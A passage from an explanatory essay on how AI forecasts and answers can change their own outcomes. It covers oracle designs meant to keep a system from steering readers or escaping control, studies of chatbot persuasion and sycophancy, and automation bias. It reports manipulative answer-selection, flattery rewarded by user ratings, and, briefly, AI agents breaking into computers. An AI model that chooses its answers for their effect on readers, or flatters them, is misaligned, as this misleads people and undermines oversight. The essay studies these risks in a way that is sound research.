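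How often this happens depends on how strongly readers react. If every extra percentage point in the announcement moves the real chance by less than a point, there is exactly one self-consistent answer, so accuracy alone determines what to announce. Several answers are possible only if, somewhere, an extra point in the announcement adds more than a point to the real chance. In Heitzig's example, it adds 1.17 points around the 80% mark. Palacio-Vera's distinction between "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same, helps show where to look for several self-consistent answers. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and their reactions pull the forecast towards a single answer. Customers in a bank run and many investors are trackers.

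People can also test whether a prediction affects its outcome by assigning predictions at random and comparing the results, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose in *Actions Have Consequences*. Suppose borrowers are rated "safe" or "risky" at random, and 10% of the "safe" group and 50% of the "risky" group default. By the paper's simplest formula, about 10 borrowers per group are enough to detect the effect. If the rates are 10% and 12%, it takes about 1,900 per group. Weak effects can therefore go unnoticed, and few hospitals would agree to assign mortality forecasts at random.

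### Why scoring accuracy makes it worse

Training the system for accuracy doesn't make it neutral between true answers, because the usual ways of rewarding accuracy also reward answers that make the outcome more predictable. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives honest forecasts the best expected score, provided that the forecast can't affect the outcome. If the founder's system announces p, its expected squared error is r(1 − r) + (p − r)², where r is the chance that results from the announcement. The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second how wrong the announcement is.

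The expected error of the honest answers is 0.09 at 10%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. But announcing 0% produces a real chance of 5% and an expected error of 0.05, and announcing 100% also gets 0.05. So the two answers with the lowest expected error are both false. A system that gives either one loses some accuracy but makes the outcome more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never self-consistent, even when only one self-consistent answer exists. In the paper's toy simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. Two of the researchers, Treutlein and Hudson, had explained the result earlier in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, using the example of a trader who owns many shares that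 pay out if a candidate wins. The trader will buy a few more at a loss if that makes the candidate look stronger, because it raises the value of the trader's existing shares. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that oracles of this kind "essentially act like agents".

Changing the scoring rule helps a little. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence is bounded, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best answer arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

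The result depends on training giving the system credit for how its answers change the world. If training only moves each answer towards whatever happened after the last one, it ends at self-consistent answers, which come true when announced, as Treutlein and Hudson showed in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The founder's chance of success then depends on where training began, and not on any preference in the system. If the system first announces 40%, the success rate is 31%. It then announces 31%, and the rate falls to 23%, then 17%, then 14%, and finally settles at 10%. If it starts at 85% instead, its answer climbs to 90%.

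### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the incentive altogether. They assumed the worst, a superintelligent system that would escape if any answer could get it out. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. People ask a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
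2. The system writes its answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the system gets no reward and shuts down, and people then read the answer.

The reward is I × S, where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. Because the system can be rewarded only for an answer nobody reads, it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

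In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits perfectly when nobody saw its forecasts, but its error never went away when people did. For the company that would have made 6, it forecasts 6, and the company makes 7.8 if people see the forecast. The self-consistent forecast, which would come true once people saw it, is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

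Heitzig objects that the premise, "assuming I never learn this answer", is false whenever someone uses the system, and that anyone who reads the answer knows this. In the startup example, Heitzig puts the founder's chance at 40% if she hears nothing, so the counterfactual oracle tells her 40%. Once she and her investors have read that answer, her chance is 31%.

The objection is right about forecasts but weaker for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A town that hears "the river will flood if you carry on as you are" doesn't mind when its new wall prevents the flood. The counterfactual answer is still true of a world where the town carried on as before, and it misleads only readers who take it as a statement about their own world.

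This design leaves the system no choice, but its designers still decide what counts as unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, they will spoil the first oracle's answer, because it may predict the world in which they read the second oracle's answer. It must also be possible to check the answer after an erasure. "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if doctors try the treatment even when nobody has seen the forecast.

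### A short list of answers

Their other design lets people read every answer but limits the system to a short list of answers the designers believe are safe. The system gets its reward after each question and ignores later ones, so it can't spread a dangerous message over several replies. Splitting a question between two systems brings back that risk. If 5 bits are safe and the answer needs 10, two systems that each supply half could together send a message that neither could send alone.

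This limits what the system can say, so it defends well against an answer that talks the reader into something. It doesn't help the founder, though, because choosing among 10%, 80% and 90% takes less than 2 bits and decides her prospects. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this and recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the system said nothing. They warn against questions where naming a possibility makes it likely, because the system is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Of all the remedies, this one leaves the system the most choice.

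### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Boeken and colleagues change the question instead. In their Covid-19 example, no single forecast is correct, but two conditional forecasts are. A surge is certain without distancing and won't happen with it. Both forecasts remain true even if the government reads them and imposes distancing. Climate scientists do something similar when they predict temperatures for several levels of air pollution.

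This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the thing named after "if". In the Covid-19 example, that thing is the government's decision, and the forecast has no other effect on the outcome. The founder's forecast can affect her outcome in at least two ways, through money and through effort, so "60% if the investors pay, 8% if they don't" (invented figures) could still be wrong if reading 8% makes her give up. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which things influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when this condition holds. The test with two readers also works under this condition, since the correct answer no longer depends on how the reader reacts to it.

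Ordinary scoring still fails, however, because only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. With squared error, the average penalty is 0.24 for an accurate forecast of 60% and about 0.07 for an accurate forecast of 8%. A system scored only on the forecast that applies could falsely tell the investors that their money would be wasted. They would keep it, and the system would get the better score on the easier forecast without anyone finding out that the other was false. Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. One applies where a forecast informs a decision, and combines the forecaster's score with how well things turn out for the person deciding. The other replaces the usual score with an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the resulting probabilities. Consequence-invariant training would also prevent the problem, because no score would ever depend on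 the investors' decision.

The remaining choice, whether to invest, belongs to the investors, as most people would want. Someone also has to choose which conditions to list, and leaving one out can matter as much as getting a number wrong.

### A written rule for choosing

The Scientist AI design splits the problem between a Predictor and a scaffold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats an announced answer as an intervention, something done to the world from outside. The Predictor only estimates what would follow each possible announcement. For the founder, these estimates are the table of r(p), and each line has a single correct value even though three announcements are self-consistent. The scaffold then picks an announcement by explicit rules that people can audit. If none is self-consistent, it can pick the one with the smallest gap between p and r(p).

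Even the forecast with the smallest error can be far off. In the Covid-19 example, the best available forecast is a 50% chance of a surge, but a surge is certain once that forecast is made.

The paper also lets the scaffold break ties in favour of the safer answer. Nearly everyone would accept that rule for a bank that would survive if the system announced a 10% chance of a run and would probably fail if it announced 90%. But following the rule means choosing an answer for its effects, which is what separates agents from answerers in the defenders' own definition. For an election with two self-consistent polls, somebody would have to decide which candidate's victory counts as the harm. People can at least read the rule and dispute it, but if such a rule is needed, the objector is right about questions of this kind.

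### Reporting a set

Heitzig wants to remove the system's choice but keep its influence, since people consult such a system to be influenced by its answers. The system reports a set of probabilities, which must contain exactly those that could result if readers took all or any part of the set as their answer.

We can build the smallest self-consistent set by starting with an empty one. If the system stays silent, the founder's chance is 40%, so we add 40%. A reader might act on "40%", which would make the chance 31%, so we add 31%. Readers might then act on 31%, or on both numbers together, so we add the resulting chances next. Each round can add values but never removes any. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest self-consistent set exists. A fixed rule determines that set, so the system has nothing to decide.

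The result is simplest if the system may report only intervals, announcing a higher chance never lowers the real one, and readers never react more extremely to a range than to the single values in it. The answer then runs from the chance if the system says nothing to the value where repeated forecasts would settle. For the founder, that is 10% to 40%.

This range leaves out 80% and 90%, although either would be true if announced. Heitzig therefore also describes an even-handed version that must include every self-consistent number, which for the founder gives a range of 10% to 90%. This wider range is fair but nearly useless, since in Heitzig's model a founder who hears it has about a 41% chance, roughly the same as if she had been told nothing.

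So designers still have to choose between the two versions, and between intervals and other kinds of set. The larger weakness is the starting point, which is the system's estimate of the founder's chance under silence. If the estimate is 79%, the smallest interval is 10% to 79%, but at 81% it becomes 81% to 90%. A two-point difference would turn a pessimistic report into an optimistic one, and nobody can observe the true figure once the system has answered. A system with a hidden preference would need to distort only that estimate. Heitzig lists estimating reactions to answers that the system never gives as an open problem.

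Conditional forecasts seem the best of these remedies when people can tell how an answer might change the outcome, because such forecasts leave the decision with those it affects. When nobody can tell how, an honest range is probably better than a single number, even if the range is too wide to be much help.

### Whether trained systems use this channel

In theory, a system could gain by choosing among forecasts, but it might never learn to do so in training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, which is a worse answer in that round, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict.

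Programs that learned by ordinary step-by-step correction passed the first test and kept predicting zero. Many failed when population-based training was added, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Failures were especially common in large populations with frequent replacement, although the accuracy measure was the same. A second test rewarded a program for sacrificing its present score to improve its next one. In that test, a common learning method failed in three of five runs even without such selection.

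The team also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed what readers liked and who kept visiting. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests shifted faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that the weaker ones couldn't learn to benefit from changing users' interests. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier manipulation, nearly eliminated the failures in the small tests but didn't work for the recommender.

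These were toy systems, and the researchers built the opportunity into them, but the experiments support one part of the case for consequence-invariant training quite directly. Keeping the versions that score best after their answers have taken effect can produce a system that exploits those effects, even if the learning within each version doesn't reward doing so.

The more recent evidence concerns language models and is less direct. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that practised on already resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It could use only information from before a cutoff date, and its developers trained it to favour the forecasts that came closest to the outcome. Because the events were already over, the model couldn't make its forecasts more accurate by influencing them. Developers can therefore train forecasters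 on outcomes safely in this respect, as long as the outcomes are settled before the model forecasts them.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that later training changes how a model treats its own words. A model trained only to predict text cannot influence that text, so it gains nothing by modelling the consequences of its output. After further training as an assistant, models recognise text they have generated and react to it. They are less uncertain than the original model when they begin replying to an ambiguous prompt, and become more uncertain if someone inserts words that depart from the topic they had planned. This suggests that such models have one of the abilities needed to pick convenient forecasts. It isn't evidence that they do so, because the findings concern the model's own next words rather than outside events such as bank runs or startups.

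## Answers that persuade or manipulate

A published forecast can cause a bank run only if customers believe it. Researchers have measured such changes in belief far more thoroughly than their consequences. In experiments with tens of thousands of participants, chatbots have shifted opinions, collected signatures and raised money using only words. But an answer can influence people without steering them, so the size of its effect doesn't show whether the system was acting on its reader.

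### Three ways an answer can move someone

A man adds up his debts on a pocket calculator and despairs at the total. The answer affected him, but the calculator would have shown the same total to someone who wasn't upset by it. Only one answer was correct, and the calculator's makers never adjusted its answers according to how people felt about them.

Now suppose he describes his debts to a chatbot trained on users' ratings. It tells him he is handling things well. Nobody planned to mislead him, but people rate reassurance highly. Earlier users' reactions shaped the answer, even if no part of the system predicts how he will react.

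A lender could also instruct a chatbot to get the man to take out another loan. The chatbot would then choose its facts, their order and its tone to make him more likely to sign.

The selection test asks whether an answer would change if the reader's reaction changed. By this test, the lender's chatbot is steering its readers and the calculator isn't. The chatbot trained on ratings is harder to place, because steering is always towards a particular outcome. Its training favours the answers that readers rate highest, regardless of how well those readers manage their money afterwards. If readers came to prefer bluntness, further training would make the chatbot blunt. If its reassurance began to ruin more people but they kept rating it highly, training wouldn't change its answers. So training steers towards approval, and the ruin is a side effect.

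Checking that answers are true doesn't separate these cases either. The calculator has only one correct total to display, but a chatbot that knows ten relevant facts about a loan and has room for four can choose among 210 sets of facts without saying anything false. Some of those sets will lead more people to take the loan than others, and a check that catches false statements would miss a selection made for that reason.

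### Shifting opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the models which side to argue on each of 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

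On average, the chatbots moved people's opinions 9.4 points further than those of a control group. Among people who had initially disagreed, the average was 15.2 points. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. Although many people have already made up their minds in elections, the conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements usually do. They lasted only three to five rounds, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

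### What made the chatbots persuasive

In the 2025 British experiments, giving models information about a participant's views and background added less than one point to their persuasive effect, though many people had feared that chatbots would win arguments by tailoring them to each person. Larger models persuaded better, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The training that developers add later could matter more, as two GPT-4o versions of similar size differed by 3.5 points. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in the conversation, and chatbots did best when they supplied the most facts and evidence.

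Those facts were often wrong. An automated checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was right 62% of the time when told to focus on information, and 78% of the time otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would move opinion by 15.9 points. The chatbot would make 22 checkable claims in a conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, so a participant would see six or seven inaccurate claims instead of the usual one.

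The models' errors look more like a by-product of producing a great many claims than a deliberate means of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". But in a commentary on the election study, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because their knowledge is better on some subjects than others.

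In one part of the British study, the system did steer participants by selecting replies for their effects. A second model predicted how far each of several draft replies would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the draft with the highest prediction. The effects were small. For open models, which are published for anyone to run, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Across the commercial models, it raised persuasion by only about 0.6 points.

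The weak effect of tailoring is a problem for the selection test. If roughly the same arguments work on nearly everybody, a system trying to persuade may give every reader nearly the same answer, and a tester comparing those answers would find little difference. It would help to compare the facts it chooses with those chosen by a system that nobody had directed toward a conclusion.

### From opinions to actions

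In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did, because people can agree with a petition and never sign it. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations took about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address.

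Participants in the first experiment were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than people who had chatted about something neutral, and they gave about 8p more to the organisation behind it. In the second experiment, which used different persuasive approaches, the difference in signing was 19.7 points.

A conversation's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on petition signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Supplying facts about the issue was the best of eight approaches for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

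So a chatbot can get people to act without changing their minds, by prompting them to do what they already favoured. This makes the opinion studies a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, whether it shifts opinion a lot or barely at all.

### Chatbots against people

Effects like these would be less remarkable if any articulate person could match them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments they discussed British policy questions, and opinion moved as follows, in points on a 100-point scale:

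| Human persuaders | Shift the humans achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of participants who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

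The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still finished 4.1 points behind it. They matched it only when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait a minute and a half before sending each one. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

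This is some evidence for limiting an oracle to a short list of permitted answers, since a system that can say less has less influence. Such a list is far more restrictive than a 55-word cap, but it probably needs to be, because the restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly ten points, as much as a coached debater did.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control group, they increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

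Most of this had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

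### Outside a paid survey

All these participants were paid and had agreed to read what a stranger sent them. Those in the election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's summary says it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get unpaid people to sustain a text conversation for 14 minutes, the typical length in their policy experiments. Signing a petition and giving away part of £1 are also small commitments.

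The comparison with people has its own limits. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, and they were strangers to the participants. A friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive. Everything also happened in writing, where a machine's speed helps it most.

These are good reasons to expect smaller effects in real election campaigns, but they are less reassuring about question-answering systems. A campaign has to find an audience and hold its attention, whereas the woman with the headache comes to the system herself, wanting to know what to do. She may also come back tomorrow. The experiments mostly measured one conversation on a subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to later research whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

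Readers were also poor at noticing when a chatbot misinformed them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If people can't tell which claims are false, the accuracy of the answers depends mainly on those who build and run the system.

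### Flattery

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had instructions to persuade, but chatbots also influence people without such instructions. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them more than it should. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people.

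Researchers first tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Reddit users can misjudge such disputes, but the researchers got similar results with other human judges.

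Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply, which either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
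|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who got a flattering reply with people who got a critical one. When participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

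People nevertheless rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to use the same source again. The study didn't follow anyone over time, so this stated willingness to return is its only measure of the "dependence" in its title.

The size of the effects is also hard to interpret, because nobody received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. The 10% drop is therefore the difference between these two versions, and some of it may come from the critical version making people more contrite than they would have been on their own. The researchers also chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts for the live chats, so some participants who came away surer of themselves may have been right.

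The study is stronger evidence about incentives. Models flatter people, and people reward them for it, as one would expect if training on users' ratings had produced the flattery. Cheng and colleagues think it probably did, although they didn't train any models to check.

As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers train for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. That would add W(a), what happens in people's lives, to the score alongside R(a). It might well produce kinder and wiser answers, but it would also give the system a reason to choose its words by their effect on someone's marriage, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent. Consequence-invariant training would stop rewarding the flattery, but the system might then tell people hard truths tactlessly, and a company that trained its chatbot this way might lose customers to one that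 didn't.

### Answers in court

Several American states argue that this kind of agreeableness has done serious harm. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Their letter referred to at least six deaths. Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits.

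The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced people's delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes a press release in which Arizona's attorney general blamed "a trained tendency toward agreement" for overwhelming the product's safeguards. Iowa's petition cites parents who say that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe and that he died after taking it, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026).

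In these allegations, ChatGPT only replied. Other parts of the suits concern AI agents that broke into companies' computers, which raises a different problem. The allegations about replies mix different kinds of influence. Wrong advice about drugs could be a plain mistake, like an error in a printed leaflet. If ChatGPT encouraged a delusion because agreement earns good ratings, that would be an effect of training on approval. Some of the states' language, such as the charge that ChatGPT is "coaching" people to harm themselves, suggests a purpose, but a model that agrees with whatever a desperate person proposes could produce the same transcript.

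Courts may not need to decide between them. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and creating a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), and both accusations concern the company's conduct. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) likewise attributes the motive to OpenAI, alleging that the company drew users into ever more engagement to raise its market value.

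OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It said it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards, and Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. No court has yet established any of the allegations.

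The cases involve terrible outcomes, but they can't show that a chatbot caused them, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. The experiments can test cause and effect because they have comparison groups, but ethics committees rightly confine them to petitions, small donations and minor quarrels. It's reasonable to infer from the experiments that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a conviction somebody already holds. Neither the cases nor the experiments can show how often that agreement leads a vulnerable person to disaster.

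### Where the aim comes from

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for. The results show what such a system can do once somebody has chosen its conclusion, and they give the objector good reason to take answers seriously as a means of influence. None of the experiments tested whether a system would choose a conclusion of its own when asked a plain question.

Looking for it would take a different study design. Researchers could put ordinary questions to several versions of a model that differ only in what their training rewarded. They could then check whether one version's choice of true facts consistently pushes readers in the same direction on matters where its training gave it an incentive. A shift in readers' opinions wouldn't be enough evidence, because accurate information also changes minds, as the calculator's results changed the man's opinion of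 his finances.

The lawsuits might produce evidence that an experiment can't. Transcripts show what ChatGPT replied, but not why its training made that reply likely. If the cases go far enough for the states to obtain OpenAI's internal records, the most useful records may be those that explain why the company released one version of the model and dropped another, and how much users' enthusiasm influenced the decision.

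## People who carry out advice without judging it

A chatbot may talk someone into signing a petition, but that person still has to type in a name and an email address. Defenders of question-answering systems rely heavily on this step because the person can refuse to take it. Karnofsky's tool proposal depends on people refusing when a plan is bad. Critics reply that people often follow on-screen instructions without judging them, like a nurse who hands out medicines without looking at the chart. Researchers can test which side is right, at least for particular people and tasks.

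### Following right advice and following wrong advice

How often people follow advice doesn't show how well they judge it. Someone who follows 85% of a system's answers might be rejecting the worst 15% or rejecting answers at random. Researchers therefore ask whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which is how *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance.

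Let h be the share of right answers that a person follows, and f the share of wrong answers they follow. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right (all the figures here are invented).

| Person | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| h = 90%, f = 80% | 810 | 80 | 9% |
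| h = 90%, f = 20% | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| h = 10%, f = 10% | 90 | 10 | 10% |

The person in the second row does little more than pass the system's output into the world. They turn down about one answer in nine, but the answers they act on are hardly better than the ones they receive. The person in the third row does filter the answers, stopping 80 of the 100 errors. The person in the last row almost never follows the advice but still isn't a filter, because they ignore right and wrong answers alike.

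The odds that a followed answer is right equal the odds that any answer is right, multiplied by h/f, where h is the share of right answers the person follows and f is the share of wrong answers they follow. This ratio is 1 for a wire, 1.125 for the person in the second row and 4.5 for the person in the third. It was 16 for the imaginary reader who approved 80% of good plans and 5% of bad ones.

Measuring f is hard because people can agree with a wrong answer without relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this problem. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them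 in only some. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. The suggestion therefore accounts for about 17 points of the agreement, and with so few cases even that gap could be chance (p = 0.09). The AI also raised the doctors' overall accuracy by about 12 points.

A stricter method records the person's own answer before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the two relevant cases. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, h is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, f is the rate at which they switch.

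### From cockpits to clinics

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in studies of aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. They attributed the bias to people turning their attention elsewhere when a machine seems to be handling a task. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on software that advises doctors and found the same tendency.

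*Augmentation or erosion?* treats a study of 27 radiologists as the clearest experimental estimate. Dratsch and colleagues showed them 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the rating was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell much less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still misread more than half of the wrongly rated mammograms. The AI was fictitious, and a product that misread 30% of mammograms would probably lose radiologists' trust before long, so the figures don't carry over directly to hospitals.

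### Puzzles with planted errors

Language models add fluent explanations to their answers, which might make people check them less. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short justification.

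In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

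The term may be a little strong for these puzzles. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. Some participants who seemed to follow the chatbot had probably already guessed the same answer. But that doesn't explain the drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, so some people must have given up a right answer or stopped looking for one.

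A second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 67.4% of right answers and 72.3% of wrong ones, so they showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart. The unhurried group did little better, following 80.3% of right answers and 74.6% of wrong ones, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 80.0% in the group without money or feedback.

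People were also poor at telling right advice from wrong in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants followed about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong. Richer displays of the advice raised both rates. Participants followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice with one version of the interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with a richer version. The ratio between the two rates was 1.2 in both cases, so the richer display made people follow more advice without making them better at judging it.

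### Doctors given wrong recommendations

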